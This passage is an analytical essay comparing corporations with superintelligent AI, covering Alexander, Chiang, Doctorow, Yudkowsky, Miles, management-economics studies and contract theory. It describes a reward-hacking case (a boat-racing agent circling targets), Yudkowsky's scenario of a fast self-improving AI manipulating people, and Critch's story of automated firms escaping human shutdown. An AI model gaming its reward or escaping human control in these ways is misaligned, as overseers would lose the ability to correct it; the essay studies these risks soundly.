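*Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, published on Slate Star Codex in January 2018, begins by accepting that companies resemble AI. Alexander classes both companies and future AIs as "non-human optimizers". He also includes evolution, which optimises for reproduction, and politics, which optimises for winning elections. Such systems can contain information about what people value without optimising for it. Facebook's staff all know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, for example, but the company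 has no incentive to do anything about it.

Alexander denies that this likeness can show that AI is harmless. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but nobody has offered that as evidence that real black holes don't exist. He thinks Chiang's argument is worse than that one would be, because companies and AI work in similar ways. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but it would be very strange to conclude from this that stars are the real fusion plants and that nobody will ever build one.

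Alexander thinks Chiang's essay depends on projection, the habit of unconsciously attributing one's own traits to other people, though Chiang doesn't use the word. As a psychiatrist, Alexander is reluctant to diagnose projection even in a patient unless he knows the person very well. He describes a woman who says she thinks her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides that she must hate them herself, then learns that the husband has been abusing the children.

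Alexander also parodies such diagnoses to show how easy they are to invent. In one parody, Einstein imagined stars that suck up everything around them because superstar physicists like him helped science departments suck up the money that should have gone to the arts. In another, Watson and Crick imagined DNA as two intertwined molecules because they worked closely together. The parodies are slightly unfair, because Alexander has just agreed that companies and AIs work in similar ways, and nobody would say that of Einstein and a black hole. But they do show that a neat resemblance is weak evidence about where an idea came from.

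Finally, Alexander disputes Chiang's account of where the fear of AI began. He traces it to Nick Bostrom at Oxford and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. He says the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. He compares Chiang's argument to dismissing global warming because some of the Hollywood celebrities who campaign against it behave badly.

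Alexander could have gone back much further, since Norbert Wiener was worrying in 1950 about machines that follow instructions too literally. But Chiang himself wrote that people had been giving such warnings for some time, and that only the amount of attention was new. Earlier warnings rebut the idea that Silicon Valley invented the fear, which Chiang never said, but they don't explain why so many technologists came to believe in the danger.

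The reply contains almost no argument that AI is dangerous, and a reader called Sniffnoy complained about this. Alexander answered, "If Chiang gets around to making an object level argument, I'll answer it." Sniffnoy then pointed out that Chiang had made one when he called superintelligence such a vague idea that it could just as well be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that only proves abstract theorems. One commenter replied, in an example of the instrumental convergence argument, that a powerful enough machine that cared only about theorems would want the atoms in people's bodies to build a bigger brain. Another observed that a harmless mathematician in one laboratory does nothing to stop a dangerous AI somewhere else. That seems the better reply, because it works even if the mathematician is harmless.

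### What Chiang's defenders said

Several readers thought Alexander had missed the point. Under the Slate Star Codex post, komponisto commented that Chiang's argument is really that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is. On this reading, Chiang isn't disputing that AI is dangerous, and his comparison makes companies look bad only if the strawberry picker is frightening. Another reader, yodelyak, added that the companies most likely to build a powerful AI want money above nearly everything else, so reforming them would also make AI safer.

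This is a better argument than the one Chiang published. He wrote that he wasn't worried about a superintelligent AI "waking up", and that nobody needed to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His defenders are right that most of the essay is about companies, but Alexander is right that it also dismisses the danger of AI.

### Harm, motive and truth

The dispute involves three separate claims: that companies do harm, that fear of AI has a psychological origin, and that this fear is mistaken.

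Alexander doesn't dispute that companies do harm, and Uber's loans are a fair example. But Chiang exaggerates how single-minded companies are when he compares them to the strawberry-picking AI, since even Stross admits that real companies have several aims.

The evidence for a psychological origin is much weaker. If executives were projecting their own ruthlessness, we would expect the most ruthless to be the most afraid, and people outside business to worry less. Chiang's example of Zuckerberg doesn't fit the first prediction. Hawking doesn't fit the second, and neither does the Marxist writer Nicolas Villarreal, who is unlikely to be projecting a love of monopoly. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) argues that current technology is on track for artificial general intelligence "with all the associated risks", and that left-wing scepticism about AI has distorted many otherwise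 hard-headed analyses.

Chiang and Doctorow explain the fear of AI differently. Chiang thinks executives see their own attitudes in the machine. His account describes people who admire what their companies do, whereas Doctorow, writing for Boing Boing in December 2017, thought executives were projecting their fears of "the businesses they nominally command". The same evidence fits both accounts, so it does little to confirm either. Still, business probably supplied some of the details, such as the AI's appetite for growth, even if it didn't create the fear.

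Even if Chiang was right about both the companies and their executives, it wouldn't follow that the fear is false. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A burglar may fit strong locks to his own house because he knows how easily he gets into other people's. His fear comes from his own habits, but other burglars exist, and he knows more about them than his neighbours do. Similarly, an executive who has watched a company pursue growth at everyone else's expense has some reason to worry about what a more capable system might do.

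Showing that the fear is false would require evidence about AI, and Chiang offered a little. AlphaGo Zero had become the world's best player of the board game Go within days by playing against itself, but he noted that its methods were no use for physical tasks such as cooking scrambled eggs. This evidence is relevant, but it concerns one program from 2017. Software also doesn't need to do physical tasks itself if it can pay people to do them, as Wintermute does in *Neuromancer*.

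### From company-like AI to AI as a company's tool

Chiang later made a more direct case in a 2021 New Yorker article, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* summarises its target, the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in which programs endlessly design better versions of themselves. Chiang argued that the idea looks less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. Alexander had asked for this sort of argument, and it applies to Musk's strawberry picker, which redesigns itself. But Chiang's argument doesn't remove the danger, because companies could also reach a very capable AI by steady work, and AI already writes much of their code.

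Chiang put his other view more broadly in an interview that year, saying that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism" (quoted in downes.ca's *Ted Chiang*). He extended this to most technology, saying that people worry about how capitalism will use it against them. This describes a worker's fear of losing a job very well, but it describes Musk's fear poorly, since an AI that covered the Earth in strawberries would be as bad for shareholders as for everyone else.

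In another New Yorker essay, published in 2023, Chiang compared AI to McKinsey, a management consultancy. According to NAB Amplify, he was not convinced that AI might develop its own goals and stop people from turning it off, but he thought it was dangerous because it increases the power of capitalism. TIME summarises his warning that without changes to the economy, AI could worsen inequality, weaken workers and strengthen a technology oligarchy.

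Chiang's comparison has changed since his first essay in 2017, which treated companies as machines without insight and so made them resemble the AI that people fear. In the McKinsey essay, AI is a service that managers use, and the danger comes from the managers. This argument is easier to defend because it doesn't require AI or companies to have minds and doesn't depend on anyone's unconscious motives. He still holds this view in Charlie Jane Anders's *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026), where he says it is very easy to see how AI helps capital against labour and very hard to see how it helps labour against capital.

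### Doctorow's side bet

Doctorow still uses the older comparison. *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, an April 2026 post on his blog Pluralistic, describes a debate in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Bengio thinks AI is about to become superhuman and could do terrible things. He runs LawZero, which aims to create open, auditable AI as an international public good.

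Doctorow's fears are nearly the opposite, because he expects AI to fail. He worries that salesmen will persuade bosses to replace their staff with AI that can't do the work. He also expects the seven companies that make up 35% of the S&P 500 to go bankrupt. The AI would then disappear, and nobody would be left who knew how to do the jobs.

Doctorow compares Bengio's reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and the sacrifice is small. He asks how anyone would know when they had lost the bet. The industry has already spent over $1.4 trillion without building a superhuman AI, and its leaders always want more. His question is a reasonable one for people who are spending money to build such an AI, but Bengio wants to spend money on protection from it. Bengio also thinks the danger is likely, so his case is closer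 to buying insurance in a town where houses often burn down.

Doctorow then offers Bengio a "side-bet". He says limited liability companies are already artificial lifeforms that people no longer control, and that fighting them will require open public technology much like Bengio's. He proposes to defeat the companies first, after which there may be nobody left to build a dangerous AI. If the danger remains, he will help Bengio fight it. The two men could work together on open technology, but the offer assumes there is time to defeat the companies first, which Bengio doubts.

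It is also unclear whether Doctorow thinks companies are out of control. That same month, Pluralistic's *Rights for robots* (2026) argued that legal personality lets the ruling class manufacture "people" to serve as its "botnet", a network of computers that one person commands. If so, companies are obeying their owners, and the comparison with a runaway AI fails. The post, which is mainly about whether chatbots should have rights, also calls it "madness" to ascribe personalities to corporations. Doctorow thinks a chatbot is more like a corporation than a river basin, and that treating corporations as persons has left people with less empathy for living things.

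Doctorow's book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* came out in June 2026. Jain (2026), in *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, found him untroubled by AI as an existential threat. Larkin (2026), in *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way*, reported that he wants people to be angry about technology monopolies but not "blindly terrified" of AI. In *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, an admirer who had just taken a course on AI risk objected to his cynicism about the safety movement.

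In Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), an interview from October, Doctorow gives a reason to worry that doesn't depend on companies being alive. Experts have power because they can refuse to work for people with money, and he thinks investors love AI for the prospect of replacing expertise with spending. Refusal by staff is one of the main restraints on companies. If AI removed that restraint, a company would become more like the machine in his 2015 column, whether or not its owners remained in charge.

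### Which problems belong to capitalism

In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders took up Chiang's remark about capitalism in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* and tried to distinguish the two kinds of problem more carefully. They imagine an AI assistant for doctors. It could give each doctor more time with patients, or managers could give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. They say market incentives, not technology, will decide which happens. A tendency to mix up facts, by contrast, is a technological problem.

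Some problems come from both the technology and the choices companies make. Schneier and Sanders list flattery as technological, for example, but they also say that developers choose to train models that please their users. Their remedies are mostly economic, such as taxing profits, enforcing competition law and making companies responsible to more people than their main shareholders. They don't want to slow AI down, and they welcome the smaller, cheaper models that Chinese developers give away.

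A reader objected that AI models' abilities themselves are the danger. Free models let anyone hack cheaply, and the reader expected bioweapons to follow. This objection seems right but incomplete. A criminal can misuse a free model whether or not its developer wanted to make money, and a tax on the developer's profits would not stop him.

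## Yudkowsky's comparison of corporations and superintelligence

Scott Alexander accepted that companies resemble AI, but denied that this made AI harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky questions the resemblance itself in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped set up. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first groups to work on AI risk. He goes through the abilities that would make an AI dangerous and asks whether companies fully have each one, rather than calling companies slightly superintelligent because ability comes in degrees.

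Corporations have some of the abilities of a superintelligence. Because a company consists of people, it can reason about almost any subject, understand its own position in the world, and work out what others are thinking in order to deceive them. Yudkowsky questions how much a company adds to what its members could do without it.

### Aircraft and Go

Companies help most with work that many people can share. Yudkowsky's example, like Stross's, is a Boeing airliner. He contrasts this with a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010. The company could have let its best player choose the moves, but Yudkowsky thinks the other employees would have added little and the company would have lost to the world champion.

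Some arithmetic shows why dividing the work matters so much. Suppose a design has 100 parts, and 100 engineers each design all of them. The scores for each part have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of one point. Good and bad parts partly cancel out within a complete design, so the totals have a standard deviation of only 10 points, and the best of the 100 designs will beat the average by about 25 points. If the company instead takes the best version of every part, it gains about 2.5 points on each, or 250 in total. That is 25 standard deviations above the average complete design, which no engineer working alone could hope to reach.

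The calculation assumes that the parts fit together no matter who designed them. In a real aircraft they don't fit automatically, and much of Boeing's work is making them fit. In Go the assumption fails completely, because a move is good or bad only as part of a plan.

Yudkowsky thinks that business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. In his view, companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their own chief executive. He offers no data for this.

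### The best idea in the company

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, built a small model of the problem. When a company can't divide a task, it can still ask everyone for an idea and use the best one. Miles assumed that the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. The table shows the average score of the best idea in groups of different sizes.

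| People | Standard deviations above the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 111 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 165 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 177 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 197 |
| 7 billion | 6.4 | 228 |

These scores are higher than the ones Miles reports. He says that the best idea from 100 people is about 25% better than one person's, and that 1,000 people reach about 135. Those figures fit a standard deviation of roughly 10, not the 20 he states. His main point still holds, because each improvement takes far more people than the last. Going from 100 people to 10,000 adds about 1.3 standard deviations, but going from 10,000 to a million adds only one more. For a group of *n* people, the best idea's average score can't be more than √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm, and this limit rises very slowly.

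Miles points out that the model overestimates companies because it assumes that people's ideas are independent, when colleagues often have the same training and read the same reports. If half of the variation in quality is common to everyone in the group, the best of 100 ideas falls from 2.5 standard deviations above the mean to about 1.8.

The model also assumes that the company can identify its best idea. If the boss's errors in judging ideas are as large as the differences between the ideas, the idea the boss picks from 100 is also only about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. With both problems, the figure is about 1.0 for 100 people and 2.0 for a million. Thirty people with independent ideas and a perfect judge would do slightly better than a million people with both problems.

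Miles illustrates the problem of judgement with a 2016 game of Go, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake. The move more or less won the game. Somebody in a company of Go players might have suggested it, but Miles thinks the people in charge would almost certainly have rejected it. A company can therefore use only the ideas that its decision-makers recognise as good.

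The bell curve is a more doubtful assumption, and it may lead the model to underestimate companies. It makes extremely good ideas very rare, whereas most inventions are worth little and a few are worth a fortune. If an idea twice as valuable were only four times as rare, a group a hundred times larger would have a best idea about ten times as valuable, whatever the size of the original group. But a valuable idea need not be difficult, so large companies may find very profitable ideas without finding any that are beyond a clever person.

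The model also leaves out something that happens in any decent meeting, which is that people improve each other's ideas.

### Kasparov versus the World

Yudkowsky and Miles both mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the strongest player of his time, beat a team that anyone could join online. In his essay *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen, a physicist interested in how people collaborate, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the game.

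Microsoft organised the game, which began in June and lasted four months. Each side had a day to move, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part, with over 5,000 voting on a typical move. Not all of them were experts, and on one move 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves.

Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, had easily beaten an internet crowd in 1996. This time Microsoft provided a discussion forum and four teenage advisers, all strong players but well below Kasparov's level. One of them, Irina Krush, was fifteen and had recently become the US women's champion. She was the only adviser who paid much attention to the forum. She collected its best suggestions, exchanged ideas with grandmasters, and published an analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves, the replies to them and the arguments for each.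 This helped people avoid spending time on moves that others had already refuted.

On the tenth move, Krush recommended a move that nobody had played in any recorded game, and Kasparov called it a great move. The World followed her recommendations from then until the 50th move. Computer analysis later proved that the game was still a draw with best play at that point. On the 54th move, the World followed Krush's recommendation of a pawn advance, which lost by force. Étienne Bacrot, another adviser, had suggested a move that would have held the draw. The World resigned eight moves later. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, and admitted that he had been reading his opponents' forum.

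Nielsen considers this convincing evidence that large groups can solve creative problems that none of their members could solve alone. A reader called Steven, a strong player, thought the crowd hardly mattered, and that Kasparov was playing Krush and a few grandmasters while thousands of people voted as they were told. He would have bet on any three ordinary grandmasters to beat Kasparov at one move a day, because he thought discussing ideas was so useful. Another reader, who had voted in the game, remembered that by move 18 he hardly looked at the other advisers' suggestions. Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions, which reached the board through Krush.

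Both sides of that argument accept that a group can play better than its best member, which Miles's model doesn't allow. They disagree about whether that takes three people or 50,000. But the losing move illustrates Miles's point well, because the World had a sound idea available and failed to recognise it.

A single game can't settle much, especially as both sides used computers and the slow pace took away some of Kasparov's advantage in calculation. But the contrast with Karpov's easy win suggests that organisation matters more than numbers. A well-run company works more like Krush's analysis tree than like a ballot, so it may do better at strategy than Yudkowsky expects, although the World had that tree and still lost to one man.

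### Speed and self-improvement

Extra staff can't speed up work that has to happen in order. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work finished in a given time, from latency, the time needed to finish any one task. A computer disk sent by post can carry more data than an old dial-up connection could deliver in the same time, but none of it arrives for days. Companies similarly get through a great deal of work but react slowly.

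Computer scientists describe the limit with Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence, *n* workers can do the whole job at most 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times as fast as one worker. When a tenth of the job is sequential, ten people work at most about 5.3 times as fast as one, a thousand people work at most about 9.9 times as fast, and no number of people can reach ten times. The same law limits what a developer gains by running more copies of a program, but a faster computer also speeds up the sequential part. A corporation can't get the same speedup from its staff, because it can't hire a person who thinks a thousand times faster.

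Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why people can control companies, since even governments can sometimes keep up with them. Stross made much the same point about seat belts.

Companies also have little power to make themselves more intelligent, because most of their thinking takes place in human brains, which they can't redesign. Arbital adds that they show little interest in the improvements they could make. For example, very few companies have an internal prediction market, where employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready by March, and the odds combine the employees' knowledge. Perhaps this is because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers.

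Yudkowsky says that other attempts to improve a company's thinking tend to smother it in bureaucracy. This seems too harsh, since procedures helped Anthropic's AI shopkeeper more than a new boss did. A company can also train its staff and buy better software. But these gains seldom lead quickly to further gains. A firm that hires cleverer engineers can't have them produce even cleverer ones the next month, whereas an AI that improved its own design might then be better at improving it again.

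### Why companies are poor maximisers

A paperclip maximiser ranks every possible outcome by the number of paperclips in it. Decision theorists have proved several results, known as coherence theorems, about agents whose choices don't fit any single scale for ranking outcomes. Under certain conditions, someone can offer such an agent a series of trades that it willingly accepts one by one, but that together leave it worse off with nothing gained in return.

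A company can behave this way even if everyone in it is consistent. Suppose that three departments vote on which of three products to develop:

- Sales prefers the phone to the tablet and the tablet to the watch.
- Engineering prefers the tablet to the watch and the watch to the phone.
- Finance prefers the watch to the phone and the phone to the tablet.

The company prefers the phone to the tablet, the tablet to the watch, and the watch to the phone, each by two votes to one. If it is working on the watch, it will pay £1 million each time to switch to the tablet, then to the phone, then back to the watch. It then has the product it started with and £3 million less. A real chief executive would probably notice, but less obvious versions of this happen when one department's project wins one year and another's wins the next.

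Yudkowsky says that neither companies nor people meet the conditions under which the theorems would make them consistent maximisers. As a more practical test, he asks whether anyone can see a better way for a company to reach its goals than the one it has chosen. People often can, though nobody should be able to improve on a perfect strategist's choice. He contrasts companies with their share prices. A large company's share price is very hard to forecast better than the market does, but it often drops just after the company has done something stupid.

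Another problem is that the people in a company have purposes of their own. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of prison, or just because he has other things going on in his life. Yudkowsky observes that companies sometimes act as if they want to survive and sometimes as if their executives are lazy.

### How well companies pursue profit

Economists have tested whether companies miss chances to make money. One of the best experiments, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013), began in textile factories near Mumbai in 2008. It tested whether badly run firms were making a mistake. Many economists doubted that they were, since if wages are very low, for instance, it might be cheaper to mend faulty cloth than to prevent the faults.

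The experiment covered 17 family-owned firms with 28 plants. The firms had about 270 employees each, which made them large by Indian standards. Consultants spent a month studying each plant and recommending changes. In 11 of the firms, chosen at random, they spent four more months helping to introduce practices from a list of 38 standard ones. These included recording defects, servicing looms before they broke down and keeping track of the yarn in the storeroom. The other firms got little more than the recommendations.

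Productivity in the plants that got the extra help rose by 17% in the first year. *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, reports that defects fell by about half. It puts the extra profit, which the firms had been missing, at around $325,000 a year for each plant.

An earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues' *Does Management Matter?* (2011), gives the reasons the consultants recorded each time a plant lacked one of the practices. Sometimes the owners had never heard of the practice, but more often they had and wrongly believed that it wouldn't pay. Many saw no need for quality control because their cloth was as good as that of other local firms. Apart from the consultants' fees, the changes cost less than $3,000 a firm.

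Competition did little to punish these mistakes, although Kuipers relies on it to explain why companies behave as if they want to survive. Owners trusted only relatives with important decisions, partly because the courts were too slow to deal with managers who stole. A well-run firm therefore couldn't grow much unless the family was large. The number of the director's brothers and sons predicted a firm's size much better than the quality of its management did (the correlations were 0.69 and 0.22). A 50% tariff on imported fabric also protected badly run firms from Chinese competitors.

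*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) followed up on the plants nine years after the experiment. Those that had received the extra help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still well ahead of the others. Plants often dropped a practice because a manager had left or the directors had no time. These firms lost profitable practices when particular people left, whereas Kuipers and Stross both describe a company as something that carries on while its members come and go.

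The experiment was small, and only 17 of the 66 firms approached agreed to take part. Firms elsewhere may be better run, but the same kind of problem exists in the United States. For *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019), Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed some 35,000 factories with the US Census Bureau in 2010 and 2015. They found very large differences in management, and 40% of the variation was between plants of the same firm. Some of these differences may suit local conditions. But management practices accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in productivity, so a single-minded maximiser would surely have copied more of its best factory's methods to the rest.

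It should be harder to find mistakes made by large American retailers, since they have plenty of data and face strong competition. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow examined the prices of 73 chains of supermarkets, pharmacies and general stores in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019). Most chains charged almost the same price for a product in all their stores, even though some stores had much richer customers or fewer competitors nearby.

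In the standard theory, the best price depends on how strongly customers react to it. If a 1% rise in price loses *e*% of sales, the best price is the cost of supplying the product multiplied by *e*/(*e* − 1). If a jar of coffee costs a shop £1, the shop should charge £1.50 where *e* is 3 and £1.67 where *e* is 2.5. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated *e* for each store and concluded that the typical chain was giving up about $16 million a year by not varying its prices more. People in the industry often blamed this lack of variation on inertia among managers, or on the fear that customers would resent paying different prices.

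Other researchers think the chains may have had good reasons for charging uniform prices. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, studied close to 50,000 products in 17,184 stores and found that a chain can't easily tell from its own data how customers' reactions differ between stores. On this account, chains charge uniform prices because they lack information rather than ambition. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) describes a Columbia Business School study of 11 million digital camera sales records from 1,600 local markets. The study found that national prices can be more profitable than local ones, depending on the competition, partly because a chain with a single national price can't easily be drawn into local price wars. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*,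 show that uniform pricing is not universal and varies from product to product.

Even if DellaVigna and Gentzkow are right, the mistake may cost fairly little. A chain that charged £1.60 for the coffee everywhere would lose about 1% of its profit on the coffee from each group of buyers where *e* is 3, and about a third of 1% where *e* is 2.5. Profit changes very little near the best price, so a chain can satisfice, setting a slightly wrong price in every store, and hardly notice the loss.

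The Indian firms and the American chains therefore miss profits on very different scales. The evidence fits Yudkowsky's view that companies are poor maximisers, but it doesn't show that they are aimless. All of these companies wanted to make money, and the textile firms changed their practices once someone showed them how.

### Rivals, law and staff

A company operates among other companies, governments, customers and suppliers, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff. Arbital also points out that much of the pressure to behave well falls on individuals. If a company could profit by murdering a rival's chief executive, the shareholders would get most of the benefit, while whoever arranged the murder would risk prison.

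A company's staff also restrain it. Yudkowsky accepts that some companies, such as those in the tobacco industry, have treated the outside world as a psychopath would. But even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. He can imagine a board trapping itself into pressing a button that turned everyone into paperclips, including the directors, but very few companies pursue an aim that harms all of their own executives, employees and shareholders.

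A paperclip maximiser would have no such people inside it. It might also be able to ignore its rivals. The leading AI project might be two months ahead of the next one when its system learns to improve itself. If that system thinks a thousand times faster than people do, two months gives it more than 160 years' worth of thought. Yudkowsky suggests it might use the time to design its own microscopic machines or become extremely good at manipulating people. It would then have no reason to bargain with anyone.

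Yudkowsky concludes that the slogan "corporations are superintelligences!" misleads people, because corporations lack most of what makes superintelligence frightening. He compares the claim that AI will be no more dangerous than companies to a joke argument that a supernova is nothing to worry about because people have managed to live with hydrogen bombs, which also work by nuclear fusion.

Yudkowsky also objects when people reply to a warning about AI by saying that companies are the real danger. He calls this derailing unless they have first shown that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. This objection is reasonable in a discussion about AI, but someone who starts a discussion about companies doesn't need to show either of those things first.

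### What tobacco companies could do anyway

The tobacco industry, which Yudkowsky mentions only briefly, is strong evidence that a company doesn't need to be superhuman or consistent to do great harm. The World Health Organization attributes more than seven million deaths a year to tobacco, over five times the number of road deaths Stross cites in his talk. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a US federal judge, ruled that the leading cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

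Nothing the companies did was beyond ordinary human intelligence. They sold an addictive product, advertised it well, and paid lobbyists and researchers to cast doubt on the evidence against it. They probably missed many chances to profit, as the chains did by charging the same price everywhere.

The restraints Yudkowsky lists also worked badly. Rival companies competed to sell more cigarettes, the law took decades to respond, and most employees stayed in their jobs. People who would refuse to press a button that killed their own families were willing to sell something that killed strangers thirty years later. Employees seem to be a good safeguard against a sudden disaster that would harm them too, but a poor one against slow harm to other people.

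Yudkowsky could accept all this, because his argument is about whether companies show what a superintelligence would be like, not about whether they are safe. Tobacco killed a great many people but never threatened to kill everyone. Still, the example gives people less reason to be reassured by the failings of current AI. A system that makes mistakes and has no consistent goal could still do a lot of damage if it were profitable and used everywhere.

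### Which differences exist in 2026

Nearly all the differences on Yudkowsky's list were predictions when he wrote it, but some now describe real systems. AI models write and program much faster than people do, and a developer can run thousands of copies of one at once. They can also find ideas that people missed. AlphaGo did so in Go, and AI has since solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Mathematics suits AI partly because a proof is easier to check than to find, which removes the problem of the boss who can't recognise a good idea.

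Yudkowsky also expected the copies to cooperate perfectly, but so far they haven't. Claudius and its AI boss were copies of one model and, unlike a manager and an employee, had no conflict of interest, yet they still worked together poorly.

AI self-improvement has partly arrived. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so today's models help build their successors. But people still decide what to train and when, and a new model takes months to produce. No system has redesigned itself within days and left its competitors behind, and several companies have models of similar strength.

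The most alarming items remain predictions. No AI has overcome a lack of money or machinery by inventing technology that nobody else could match, and none is known to have the goal of killing everyone who stands in its way. Today's systems also depend on data centres, where staff could shut them down.

Miles assumed in his video that companies don't use AI, because the comparison would otherwise be circular. That assumption no longer holds for the largest companies. A firm that uses AI models for its work can get some of their speed and can copy its best worker as often as it likes, while keeping all of a company's legal rights.

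## How AI researchers and social scientists have used the comparison

Yudkowsky asks how closely companies resemble a superintelligence. Other researchers are more interested in how they can use the comparison. Economists and lawyers have spent decades studying how to get people and organisations to do what somebody else wants, and AI developers now have much the same problem.

### A contract that forgets the vase

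Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's reward function with an employment contract. A reward function scores everything the system might do in every situation, and the system learns to score highly. A perfect contract would likewise set an employee's pay for every action in every circumstance. Economists call this a complete contingent contract and agree that writing one is usually impossible.

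People writing a contract can't think of everything that might happen, and each extra clause takes time and money. Some clauses would be useless because no court could check whether the parties had kept to them. Even an agreement that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to score well by circling the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such failures as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

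Their main example is a robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room and now has a vase in its path. To use invented numbers, suppose the robot earns one point per box, and each box takes ten seconds by the direct route or twelve if the robot goes around the vase. In an hour it can earn 360 points by going straight or 300 by going around, so it knocks the vase over. If the designer deducted 100 points for a broken vase, the detour would earn more, 300 points against 260. But the robot would still run over a laptop, because the deduction applies only to vases.

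A removal man paid 10p a box has the same financial incentive, since he would earn £36 an hour by going straight and £30 by going round the vase. He goes round anyway, because he expects that if he broke the £50 vase he would have to pay for it, lose his job, or at least feel ashamed. His contract mentions none of this, but courts read unwritten terms into contracts, and custom adds others, which people enforce through criticism and reputation.

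Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that AI will need similar help from outside its reward function. The robot would have to predict what the people around it would condemn and count that against the action, as a person does by feeling guilt. This help can't be a fixed list of values, because the right answer changes with the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, nobody will mind about the vase, unless the patients believe it is sacred.

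The prediction has become much easier since 2018, because current language models are trained on enough text to predict that people don't like having their vases broken. But a system can identify a rule and still give it no weight in its decisions. Kuipers says roughly the same about companies that have no conscience. Human employees don't always make a company follow such rules either, as the tobacco industry showed.

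Economists who study contracts also warn about the limits of measurement. A garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to invent faults, because it can count repairs but can't easily check a diagnosis. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that it can be better to weaken the reward for what is easy to measure. This is one argument for paying teachers a salary instead of a bonus for test results. Similarly, the designers of a self-driving car might reward speed less so that the car also learns to let other drivers merge.

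Another remedy is to sell the firm to the agent. A manager who owns the business bears all the consequences of running it, so their interests no longer conflict with a separate owner's. The equivalent for an AI is a reward that depends on how the whole business does. After Google's software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested that a tagging system's reward might also take account of lost users, lost advertising and bad publicity. Google, which they call "also an artificial agent", already responds to such things through its staff, customers and investors.

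This would align the software with the company, which is only half of the problem. The owners of Laster's factory, who save money while the neighbours breathe the smoke, would pass the same priorities on to its AI.

### Companies that trade with each other

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is the ability to get one's choice carried out, which depends on having the necessary information. A board can keep the first long after it has lost the second. That is what happens to the boards in a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch calls the network of companies in it the production web. It develops as follows:

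1. Technology firms sell software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, including settling quarrels among staff.
2. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so almost everyone adopts it.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they can soon operate without any supplies from outside.
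4. One of them develops software that improves the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced most of the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
5. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Competition law offers no help, because it looks for harm to consumers and goods have never been cheaper.
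6. The directors can no longer tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are sure of the answer, they depend on the companies' factories and cannot shut them down.
7. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The details of the story don't matter much to Critch, who retells it with several of them changed but always with the same ending. In one version, the engineers lose their jobs before the managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the others have to relax theirs.

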